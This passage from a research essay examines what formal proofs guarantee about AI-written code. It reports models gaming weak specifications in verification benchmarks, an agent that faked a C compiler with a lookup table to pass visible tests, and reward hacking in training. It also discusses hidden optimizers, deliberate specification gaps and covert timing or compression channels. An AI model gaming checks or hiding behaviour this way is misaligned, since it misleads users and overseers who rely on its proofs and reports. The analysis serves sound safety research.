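All these clauses restrict the program that produces the output, but sometimes the output also does something. A hotel list is only displayed on a web page, whereas a compiler's output is a program that somebody will run, with its own access to files and networks. A pure, memoryless and fast compiler can still write a program that is none of these. A time limit on the compiler doesn't prevent this, because a program that runs forever can be two lines long, and a search routine is also short.

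Thompson's compiler needs no network connection and no memory between calls to put its backdoor into the machine code it returns. Another program could likewise include an optimizer in its output while obeying every limit placed on the program itself.

The remedy is to apply the clauses to the output too, much as Lampson's transitivity rule extends confinement to the programs that a confined program calls. For compilers, the theorem does this. If p is a source program, C(p) its compiled version and Q any postcondition, Conoly and colleagues prove, in the simplest case,

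```
for every p and every Q:
  if p always terminates and meets Q, then C(p) always terminates and meets Q
```

Q can also limit the leakage trace, adjusted for the different addresses that machine code uses. The limits proved for the source program then hold for the compiled program too. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues verified a C compiler that likewise keeps constant-time programs constant-time (*Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*). But a compiler can only pass on limits that the source program has, so if the source program may use the network, the compiled program may too.

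An AI that writes a program from a specification, rather than translating existing code, has no source program whose limits it could preserve. The specification must therefore state every limit on the program's results, effects, state, leakage and resource use. If that program also writes programs, the same limits must apply to the programs it writes. This can repeat any number of times as long as each output is a formal object with a precise meaning, and it ends when the last program returns plain data such as a sorted list.

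Suppose a verified planner returns the cheapest schedule for building a warehouse that meets every stated constraint. A proof can cover the schedule's dates and sums, but not what happens when people carry it out. The schedule might include installing a particular supplier's control software. If that software contains an optimizer, the planner has delivered it without breaking any limit on its own outputs, effects or resources. The user could forbid software in schedules, or require that any software come with its own specification and proof. But they would have to think of this risk first, along with every other effect that carrying out a plan could have.

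## Experiments with verified code written by language models

The clauses of the tightened specification protect a user only if somebody writes them. In published experiments, language models have mostly worked from plain input-output specifications, some of them faulty. The results give some idea of how models handle behavior that these specifications don't cover.

### Trivial answers to weak specifications

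The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues contains 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 7,141 in Lean. They collected the specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them from one language into another. In September 2025, at least one of nine models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks that remained after quality checks. The best single model for Dafny was Claude Opus 4.1, which solved 67.5%, and the best for Verus and Lean was GPT-5, which solved 30.9% and 17.9%.

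Models sometimes tried to get around the checker, so a script searched every answer for known tricks. One trick is to add the statement `assume(false)`, after which Dafny accepts anything. Another is to replace the postcondition with "true". Bursuc and colleagues had also feared that a model might comment out the specification by opening a comment in the part of its answer before it and closing the comment in the part after it, but no model did this.

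Some successes meant little even though the model hadn't cheated. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful programs for each combination of language and source, at most 125 in all. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models returned a trivial program that met it. This was a correct answer to the task as set, because the models had no description in ordinary language, or any other statement besides the specification, of what the user wanted.

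These percentages describe only the tasks that models solved. Weak specifications are probably more common among these tasks than in the whole benchmark, since they are easier to meet. Bursuc and colleagues excluded 4,006 Lean tasks from their main figures because the specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of those, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks.

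A model trained against the verifier can learn to look for such openings. In an MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a small open model on Dafny tasks from one of the benchmark's sources. The model received the full reward of 1 when Dafny accepted its program, and a small fraction of that when the program only compiled. On tasks held out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

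Tan then examined the programs the model wrote for five of those tasks during training. They had become short and repetitive. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The thesis calls both "specification hacking", but only the cowbell program would be useless to a user. The farm program is correct, and its only fault is that researchers can't use it to judge the model's ability to write algorithms.

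Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from shortcuts. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the intended task, and for how much of the solution it revealed. Only 1,149 tasks passed. When he repeated the training on these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, which must explain part of this drop. A larger model that could make four attempts and read the verifier's error messages did better, and training raised the share of held-out tasks it solved from 5.4% to 31.1%.

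The thesis also contains a newer result for Lean, from a pilot set of vericoding tasks on which Tan used software that splits a proof into smaller goals and repairs the failed ones. With the same underlying model, the success rate rose from 46.2% to 69.2%. The pilot set is only a small part of the benchmark, so this figure doesn't replace the 27% for Lean as a whole.

### What the verifier had accepted

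In the vericoding benchmark, the model receives the specification. In the experiments of Vempaty and colleagues, the model writes it too, starting from a description in ordinary language. They argue that "verified" then covers three separate questions, which they check in turn:

1. *Acceptance.* Does the verifier accept the program and its proof?
2. *Binding.* Does at least one postcondition refer to a predicate or function that the separate specification file defines?
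3. *Fidelity.* Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

The "maximum" function described earlier, which returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], passes the first two checks because its weak postcondition refers to `MaxCorrect`, a predicate defined in the specification file. To expose the weakness, someone has to test the postcondition on a result known to be wrong, such as 0 for this list. Dafny also accepts a version of the function with no postcondition, but that version fails the binding check because the method never refers to `MaxCorrect`, even if the predicate defines the maximum perfectly.

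All the experiments used Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each problem. Vempaty and colleagues used three benchmarks of Python exercises to reproduce a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. In this method, the model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
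| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted samples that passed the binding check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. Dafny had proved a few properties of these samples, such as termination, but not that they return the right result.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. The example in the prompt, which came from the original method, has no postcondition either. It lists expected results for particular inputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof and tests only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 copied this pattern. The binding check is also crude, as Vempaty and colleagues point out. It fails a method that states its postcondition directly, such as that the result is twice the input, but passes one that refers to a predicate that is always true. Most of the code worked, with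 92.6% of the HumanEval samples passing the ordinary tests, so users of such a system would have had good programs with certificates that guaranteed almost nothing.

In the second group of experiments, Vempaty and colleagues used a pipeline they had built. Seven agents, all running on Opus 4.7, plan the program, write specifications and code, and repair failed proofs. Every component must pass the binding check. On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 short exercises, 1,080 of 2,080 samples were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems from a benchmark called VeriContest, 1,545 of 6,870 samples were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed hidden tests.

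A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but the fault could also lie in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, or the tests themselves. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined a benchmark of larger programming tasks and found that 25 of its 98 graded milestones had tests that depended on a name or file path that the description never gave and an agent could not infer. Ding found almost no such cases in benchmarks whose makers had screened or written the tasks for their tests, so the short exercises used here are probably less affected.

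Of the programs written for VeriContest problems, 1,316 passed their tests and were fully verified. Vempaty and colleagues compared the specifications of these programs with reference specifications, and only 535 (40.7%) passed. The 781 failures are an upper limit on the number of weak specifications, because a specification can also fail by being too strict. Still, a program can evidently give the right answers while its proof establishes something other than what the user asked for. The user may never notice if the program's author is honest, but a dishonest author could have verified a worse program against the same loose specification.

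Whether the model has already written the code when it writes the specification also matters. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for C programs, some of them faulty. The verifier accepted faulty programs under the generated specifications fairly rarely. When it did, the model had more often adapted the specification to the fault than written one that was merely too weak. A user who lets one model write both should therefore check the specification against the original request, not against the code.

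### Measuring how much a specification leaves open

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tests specifications by running them on wrong outputs. The researchers assembled 1,006 problems from programming competitions, each with a description, a specification for Verus, a Rust program and a proof. They call a specification complete if every program that meets it solves the problem. To look for incomplete specifications, they generated wrong outputs in three ways. A language model wrote plausible but flawed versions of each program, a tool made small mechanical changes to the code, and a further step altered correct outputs directly. Half of the problems had more than 2,600 wrong outputs each.

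Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that accepts or rejects a given output. If the program accepts a wrong output, the postcondition is incomplete. In one problem, for example, the solution must return the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or [-1, -1] if the number is absent. The specification didn't require each position to be either -1 or at least zero, so it accepted [-9, -8]. Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the others by hand. The process exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, in about 6% of the problems, although the specifications were short and described well-known exercises, and human experts had already reviewed them for completeness.

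Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, tested specifications by changing the program instead of the output. In their benchmark, FormalBench, a model writes a specification for each of 700 correct Java programs. If the verifier confirms that the original program meets the specification, the completeness score is the share of mutants (slightly faulty copies of the program) that violate it.

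FormalBench's method and VeriContest's can disagree, as the hotel offers show. When merge sort combines two sorted halves, it compares the next offer in each half and takes the left one if its price is less than or equal to the right one's. A mutant might replace "less than or equal" with "less than", so that it takes the right-hand offer first when the prices are equal. The list is still sorted by price, but offers with the same price no longer keep their original order. The specification without a tie rule accepts this mutant, which lowers its FormalBench score. By VeriContest's definition, the same specification is complete if the user asked only for sorted offers, because no permitted output is wrong. The mutation score can therefore reveal choices that the specification leaves open and the user never thought to restrict, though it counts mutants, not permitted outputs.

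Testing on wrong outputs also requires knowing which outputs are wrong. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), which describes the benchmark as of September, lists 61 problems separately because each needs its own judging program to assess the output. Those problems have no test suites. A problem usually needs such a judge when it has several acceptable answers, and such problems leave the code's author the most choice.

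Le-Cong and colleagues compared their score with human judgment on 20 specifications. The eight that people considered complete averaged 0.91 and the other twelve 0.77, with a wide spread among the twelve. The score's ranking agreed well with the human one, but a score of 0.85 could easily belong to either group. *Spec-Harness* notes that the score exists only for specifications that the program provably meets, so a model's score has to be read alongside how many of its specifications were confirmed. In early 2025, the best combination of model and prompt produced a specification that the verifier could confirm for 16.6% of the programs, and those specifications rejected 89.6% of the mutants. CodeLlama, an older model, scored 100%, but that score was based on about one confirmed specification out of 700.

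*Spec-Harness* also points out that existing methods do not check whether a model has quietly changed the program to fit its specification. Models did change some of the code in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, in which Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked them to add whatever a verifier needed to prove 303 C functions correct. The researchers read the results and found that the models had preserved the intended behaviour of the code in 91.0% of cases and that of the preconditions and postconditions in 92%. Most verification errors came from unfamiliarity with this kind of verifier, so the changes to the code may be accidental too. A checker that compares the delivered code and specification with the originals catches such changes whether or not they were deliberate.

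Models also struggle to write complete specifications. Given only the description of a VeriContest problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program 97.51% of the time, but a specification equivalent to the reference only 57.16% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an equivalent specification 27.24% of the time. GPT-5.5 produced a correct specification, program and proof together for only 6.76% of the problems, mainly because it rarely found a proof in a single attempt. With ten rounds of repair, it could prove 48.5% of a sample of 200 programs. Newer models may do considerably better, since Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the verified Sudoku solvers described earlier. But if a model improves at proofs faster than at specifications, it will produce more programs with valid proofs that they meet the wrong specification.

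### Tests in place of proofs

Most software has tests and no formal specification, and there models have taken cruder shortcuts. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents received a description and a set of visible tests, each of which covered one feature. Zhao and colleagues then ran hidden tests that combined these features in ways the description already required, and measured

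```
gap = share of visible tests passed - share of hidden tests passed
```

The most extreme case was a C compiler. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" looked up each input in the table and wrote out the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the attempts kept the one with the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

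Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. Far more often, the agents built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden pass rates a "reward hacking gap", but much of it seems to come from ordinary bad engineering. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests a lack of skill. The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

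Adding tests helped in some tasks but not in others. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Agents also aren't a reliable source of tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) reports that coding agents given detailed descriptions of 165 applications wrote test suites that caught fewer than 60% of the planted faults. Programs that agents wrote from the same descriptions passed 82% of the reference tests.

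A proof that the compiler preserves the behaviour of every source program would have ruled out the lookup table. A proof would also have ruled out the database with disconnected features, if the specification covered queries that combine them. The only shortcuts left would be those that the specification allows, like returning 0 for the cowbells. This is an improvement because a person can read a 30-line specification but can't list every input that a test suite leaves out.

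### Shortcuts and hidden optimizers

None of these studies planted an unrequested optimizer in verified code, and none reports finding one. The shortcuts they report make a program do less than its user wanted. The program returns a constant, calls a function that someone else supplied, or looks up a stored answer. None of these programs is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The C compiler in SpecBench resembles the table of routes, because all the searching happened before it ran.

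Training for verified code gives a model no obvious reason to add an embedded optimizer, which would do more than the user wanted. Any extra code also has to pass the verifier, and must at least be shown to terminate. Bursuc and colleagues found that models failed more often on tasks for which they wrote longer programs. A model rewarded only for accepted proofs should therefore drift towards short and simple code, as Tan's model did. This argument covers only aims that come from the verifier's reward. A model that had acquired some other aim might add an optimizer even if the proof became longer. In the hotel offers example, the extra code would be a few lines that sort each price group by commission.

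The experiments show that specifications can have exploitable gaps even after expert review, and that a model can exploit them without instructions or a hidden motive. In Tan's experiment, rewarding the model for passing the verifier was enough to make it do so. The reward curve seemed to show progress during training, and Tan discovered the problem only when he read the programs.

The results include no hidden optimizers, but this is weak evidence that models don't write them. Hidden tests can reveal only programs that give wrong answers, and the sorting program that maximizes commissions never gives one. To find such a program, researchers would have had to read the code, which they did only for small samples. The tasks also gave an optimizer few opportunities, because most programming exercises have one right answer for each input and the programs had no customers, payments or rivals to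 influence.

Researchers could test this question with existing tools. They could ask a model for a verified program that sorts hotel offers by price, leave the order of equally priced offers unspecified, and mention in some of the requests that one hotel chain pays the model's developer. If the programs written after that remark put the chain first among equally priced offers more often than the other programs do, the model has used its choice of order for an aim that the user did not request. The researchers could then read those programs to see whether they compare commissions as they run, which would make them embedded optimizers, or only contain a fixed rule that favours the chain.

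## Unspecified behaviour found in verified systems in use

Some verified software is in use, and people have tested it hard. When code with a valid proof has misbehaved, usually the specification left out an effect or property that mattered, the proof relied on a false assumption, or the fault was in unverified code around the verified part.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one computer fails. The study found 16 bugs: 11 in the shim layer (the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk), three in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

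They found no bugs in the protocols the computers use to coordinate, although they spent more than eight months looking and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four similar unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

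### Unverified code around the proof

Most of the shim-layer bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands but let clients put line breaks inside a command, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it discarded the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash in between would lose the data.

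The bugs in the verification tools were more alarming. IronFleet came with a 64-bit copy of the prover Z3 and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. Dafny printed its usual summary and then reported the crash. The build tool read only the summary, which listed no errors, and built the program. In this state it accepted any program, including one that asserted `false`. Unlike the Lean kernel bug of July 2026, this fault did not involve logical reasoning.

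Compilers show a similar pattern. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, of which Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 to the verified compiler CompCert.

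The programs that CompCert compiled wrongly exposed faults in its front end, which converts C into the simpler language where the proof began. Yang and colleagues found no such errors in CompCert's verified optimization passes, though they found some in the optimization passes of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, they had tested CompCert's development version for about six years of processor time without finding a program that it compiled wrongly.

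An example from 2026 involves code that AI systems both wrote and verified. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved among other things that

```
for all data smaller than 1 GB and every compression level:
  decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the code would not look verified, then gave the rest to a Claude agent with testing tools. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code 105 million times on automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

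One bug in lean-zip was in its ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proven anything. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking that the size was correct. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime asks for n + 24. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2^64 - 1, so if n has that value, the sum wraps around:

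```
(2^64 - 1) + 24  =  2^64 + 23  →  23
```

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The bug affected every Lean 4 program that could be made to request such an array, whatever its author had proven about it.

### False assumptions

A proof about part of a system depends on assumptions about the rest. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose one client stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads the request and stores a reply. If the network then delivers the first message again, the value changes back to "NA", and a third client can see the reply without the request that prompted it, which Chapar was supposed to prevent. Its developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee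 holds if the assumptions about communication hold, but the delivered system didn't satisfy them.

One of CompCert's bugs came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on memory offsets in some instructions. As a result, when a program needed a very large block of temporary storage, CompCert produced instructions that don't exist. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected them, so nobody received a faulty program.

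A proof may also allow larger numbers than a computer can store. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes the case of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range. Programmers had proven it correct, informally, for whole numbers of any size. But many programs add the two ends of the range in a 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the ends are 1.5 and 2 billion, the sum typically wraps around to -794,967,296, and the program looks for the middle at a negative position.

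As Computer Things points out, one could call this a wrong specification instead, and some of the other cases are equally hard to classify. Verdi crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function that Coq had generated from verified code called itself once for every missing entry and ran out of stack memory. The fault was in the verified function, but the proof didn't cover memory use. A memory bound like those for CakeML programs would have exposed the problem, although Fonseca and colleagues thought it was unclear how to prove such bounds for distributed systems.

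### Behaviour missing from the specification

Of the 16 bugs, the most relevant to hidden optimizers is a gap in IronFleet's specification. When a computer on a network gets no answer, it repeats its request, so a server may receive the same request twice. The specification didn't require the server to carry out such a request only once. This never harmed a user, because IronFleet's code recognized duplicates anyway. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the code to switch off the check for duplicates, the program still passed verification, even though a bank relying on it could have made the same payment twice.

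They also proved the gap from the specification alone, as in *Djinnlang*'s proof of unique outputs. IronFleet came with a counter as an example application. They combined the counter's specification with IronFleet's and proved in Dafny that the two together allow the counter to have any value after a single request to increase it.

IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, that their definition of correctness did not cover it, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether the omission was a bug therefore depends on what a user expected.

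Leftpad is a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it has a given length. Computer Things runs a collection of verified versions. Most or all of them misalign some text, because what looks like one letter can consist of several Unicode characters, as with a Hebrew letter that carries vowel marks. The programs produce the length their specifications require, but nobody proved that the result looks aligned, which depends on the font and would be very hard to state formally.

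seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, does what an abstract specification requires. They have been unusually explicit about what they left out. The proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware works as described, that the compiler, assembly code and start-up code are correct, that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly, and that devices with direct access to memory don't misuse it. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

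In 2013 the developers added a proof of a form of noninterference between programs that the kernel is supposed to keep apart. It covers leaks through memory and through the kernel's own responses, but explicitly excludes timing. Two programs that take turns on one processor can still communicate through its cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data:

1. The receiver fills the cache with its own data.
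2. The sender runs. To send a 1, it reads a lot of memory, which pushes the receiver's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver reads its data again and measures how long this takes. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

Every step obeys the rules on memory access. The seL4 group has since developed countermeasures called "time protection". Whenever the kernel switches between isolated programs, it clears the caches that they use in turn and makes the switch last a fixed time. It also divides larger shared caches between them. But some processors have no way to clear all the relevant state, so the kernel can't close every timing channel on its own.

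Users of seL4 could at least read that timing was excluded, but few people who verified software before 2018 had considered the leaks that researchers disclosed in January 2018 as Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by starting an instruction before establishing whether it should run, and they discard the results if it shouldn't. In a Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a secret byte belonging to the operating system. Before it finishes checking permission, an affected processor fetches the byte and uses it to choose which of 256 places in an array to read. It then refuses access and undoes the work, but the chosen place remains in the cache. The attacker times a read of each place, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

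Spectre attacks exploit the processor's predictions about which way a program will branch. A program may check that a position lies within an array before reading the value there. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it briefly reads outside the array and leaves evidence in the cache. A proof that the program never reads outside the array remains valid, because it concerns a model in which the processor executes only the instructions the program calls for. A leakage trace that lists the addresses accessed in such a model would also miss the leak.

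Google researchers demonstrated a Spectre attack using a packet filter that the Linux kernel's safety checker had accepted. A proof about Necula and Lee's abstract machine would not have revealed such an attack either, because that machine had no cache.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

The largest recent effort proves much less about each program than the CompCert or seL4 proofs do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published with the verification company Theorem in October 2026, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes widely used software.

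According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and started from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library and watches for trouble. For 239 of them, Claude proved roughly this, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs:

```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB:
  the compiled test program, run on x, exits normally, without
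  a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion
```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not replace the proof. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, lists some of the bugs found, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

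The property leaves nearly all of a library's useful behaviour unspecified. An XML parser that ignored its input and exited would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the result. Some fuzz tests do, for instance by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. Without such an assertion, any result is allowed, so a program that sorts 100 hotel offers could return them in any of the 100! orders, or return none. As described, the property also allows extra computation. A hidden search would only have to finish, stay within the memory limit and avoid crashing.

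People wrote these libraries over many years and had settled most of this free choice before Claude began, but the repairs still left room for it. A repair could remove a crash and allow a valid proof while making the library reject some valid files. A user would find this out only by reading the change or testing it on valid files.

According to the two news reports, Anthropic says the proofs cover only the chosen properties, entry points and inputs, and don't show that a library has no other bugs. It also says they apply only to single-threaded, self-contained programs for RISC-V processors, in a modelled Linux environment with a fixed amount of memory. Most servers and personal computers use other processors, and the proofs don't cover the different machine code that a compiler produces for them.

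In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) sees an advantage in proving facts about compiled code, because users no longer have to trust the compiler or a formal description of each programming language. They still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux, which Keles considers a huge amount to trust. He wants people to say which properties of a piece of software have been proven instead of calling it "formally verified".

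Keles also explains why the shorter phrase used to cause less trouble. When researchers announced a verified compiler or kernel, others assumed that the researchers had proven something nontrivial, because the work was hard and their reputations depended on it. Other researchers then reviewed the proofs and built on the systems, and still found bugs. AI now produces far more proofs than people can examine in this way. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs for the 123 libraries at 180 million lines, while Keles puts them at a billion. If the checker works, people only have to read the 239 properties.

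### Accidents and adversaries

Verified systems can evidently still contain unspecified behaviour, but in these cases it was mostly accidental. Fonseca and colleagues give a good explanation of why it didn't do more damage. For verified code to violate a property its developers meant to prove, the programmer has to make a mistake and the specification or the verifier has to miss it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a programmer gets some behaviour wrong one time in ten, and that the specification independently omits it one time in ten. Then both happen one time in a hundred.

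This protection depends on the author's honesty. IronFleet's specification had a gap, but its programmers had written the check for duplicates anyway because they wanted the system to work. A dishonest author could look for a gap first and then write code to exploit it, so in the illustration the risk rises from one in a hundred to one in ten. The author would need to find only one gap among many possible behaviours.

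The people who tested these systems were also looking for other problems. Fuzzers report crashes and memory errors, and Csmith's users look for compilers that disagree. An embedded optimizer that returns correct results causes none of these. The lean-zip theorem quoted above, for example, requires only that decompression restore the original data. The zlib format allows many compressed versions of the same file, so a compressor could satisfy the theorem while choosing the version that carries a hidden message, and all 105 million test runs could still have passed. There is no sign that lean-zip does this, but the tests were not designed to detect it.

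The seven-line change to IronFleet comes closest in this record to an attack by a program's author, because Fonseca and colleagues made it on purpose. They then wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and checks whether the program still verifies. When they specified which function to alter, the tool took an average of 18 attempts to disable the check for duplicates in one function, 377 in another and about 8,000 in a third.

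## The dispute over verified code as a safe product of advanced AI

Engineers who verify software usually trust the programmer and use proofs to catch mistakes. A more ambitious proposal is to accept programs from an untrusted advanced AI based only on a proof. Supporters and critics mostly agree on what a proof establishes but disagree about how much safety it provides.

### Programs in place of neural networks

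In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose deploying the most capable AI only as proof-carrying code. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, so a valid proof from a hostile AI is as good as one from a friendly AI. The checker they mention, for the proof language Metamath, is only 300 lines of Python.

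In their plan, AI discovers the algorithms, writes the code and finds the proofs. People keep control of the specification, and AI helps them make sure it includes every desirable property. This help is a weak point if the AI is untrusted, because the AI could deliberately leave room for a hidden optimizer by not mentioning the clause that would exclude it.

The deployed programs would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, neural networks are powerful because they learn well, but once they have found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. A network could write down what it has learned, or a second AI could study the network's internals and reconstruct the algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only a system with roughly human-level general intelligence could write down all its own knowledge, and that waiting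 for such a system might be too late.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares exporting a network's knowledge as verified code to spaceflight. When a scientist invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, instead of putting him on board to steer. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. He reports that AI systems' success rate at proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. That rate measures how often the systems can prove that code meets a given specification, so it doesn't test the conjecture.

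Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace generally capable AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at what it does best, so people would still deploy neural networks for some tasks and have to deal with the risks. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that the networks' algorithms can be rewritten as code. This seems plausible for route planning. For translation or conversation, where they acknowledge that machine learning beats anything people know how to code, rewriting them depends on future tools for extracting the algorithms.

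Hatfield-Dodds also considers a verified tool only a short step from an agent. Somebody will ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out and ask again:

```
repeat:
  observe the state of the world
  action = tool(state)
  carry out action
```

A proof about `tool` covers one call at a time. Even if the tool keeps no memory between calls, the next state it receives can reflect the effects of its earlier actions. A preference that has little effect on each action could therefore add up to a long-term plan over many calls. The user could specify and verify the whole loop, but would then need a formal description of how the world responds to each action.

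Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of advanced AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property holds in all of them, a proof of it exists. If no proof exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a hostile AI may find it. But a proof may exist and still be far too long for anyone to find or check, and the argument covers only properties that somebody has stated.

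One of their own examples shows how easily a specification can miss something. They think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But Jaeger and Hardin's login program could meet this specification and still reveal the administrator's password through the order of the accounts. An attacker who learns the password this way can then log in with valid credentials.

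They ask designers to assume a superintelligent adversary. Reports in 2026 of AI models exceeding their authorized scope make this precaution more reasonable. But those reports describe what agents did while carrying out tasks, and are not evidence that a model has hidden anything in verified code.

### Resistance to subversion

Proofs can also protect a program against outsiders who try to take it over. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, argues that almost any theorem about a program's behaviour rules out the most common security vulnerabilities, including those that let an attacker run code of their own. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes an input past the end of the memory reserved for it, which may let the attacker replace the program's instructions. The argument runs as follows:

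1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour B that a program on this computer could carry out.
2. Assume that some input lets an attacker run any code they like.
3. The attacker can then use that input to run code that does B.
4. The program therefore violates its specification on that input.
5. A valid proof covers every input, so no such input exists.

The person who writes the specification doesn't have to know how such attacks work, or even mention them. This is a great advantage, because attackers keep inventing new methods. Chlipala's example is a program that finds the shortest path through a network. One could prove that it returns a shortest path, that it returns some path, or only that it returns a list of points in the network. An attacker who could run any code could make the program violate all three, so proving even the weakest property rules out the attack. But the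 proof has to cover the whole running system, including the hardware.

The argument also works for a service that adds positive numbers, even if its specification requires only that every answer be positive. An attacker in full control could make the service return zero. If someone has proven that it never returns zero, no attacker can gain full control.

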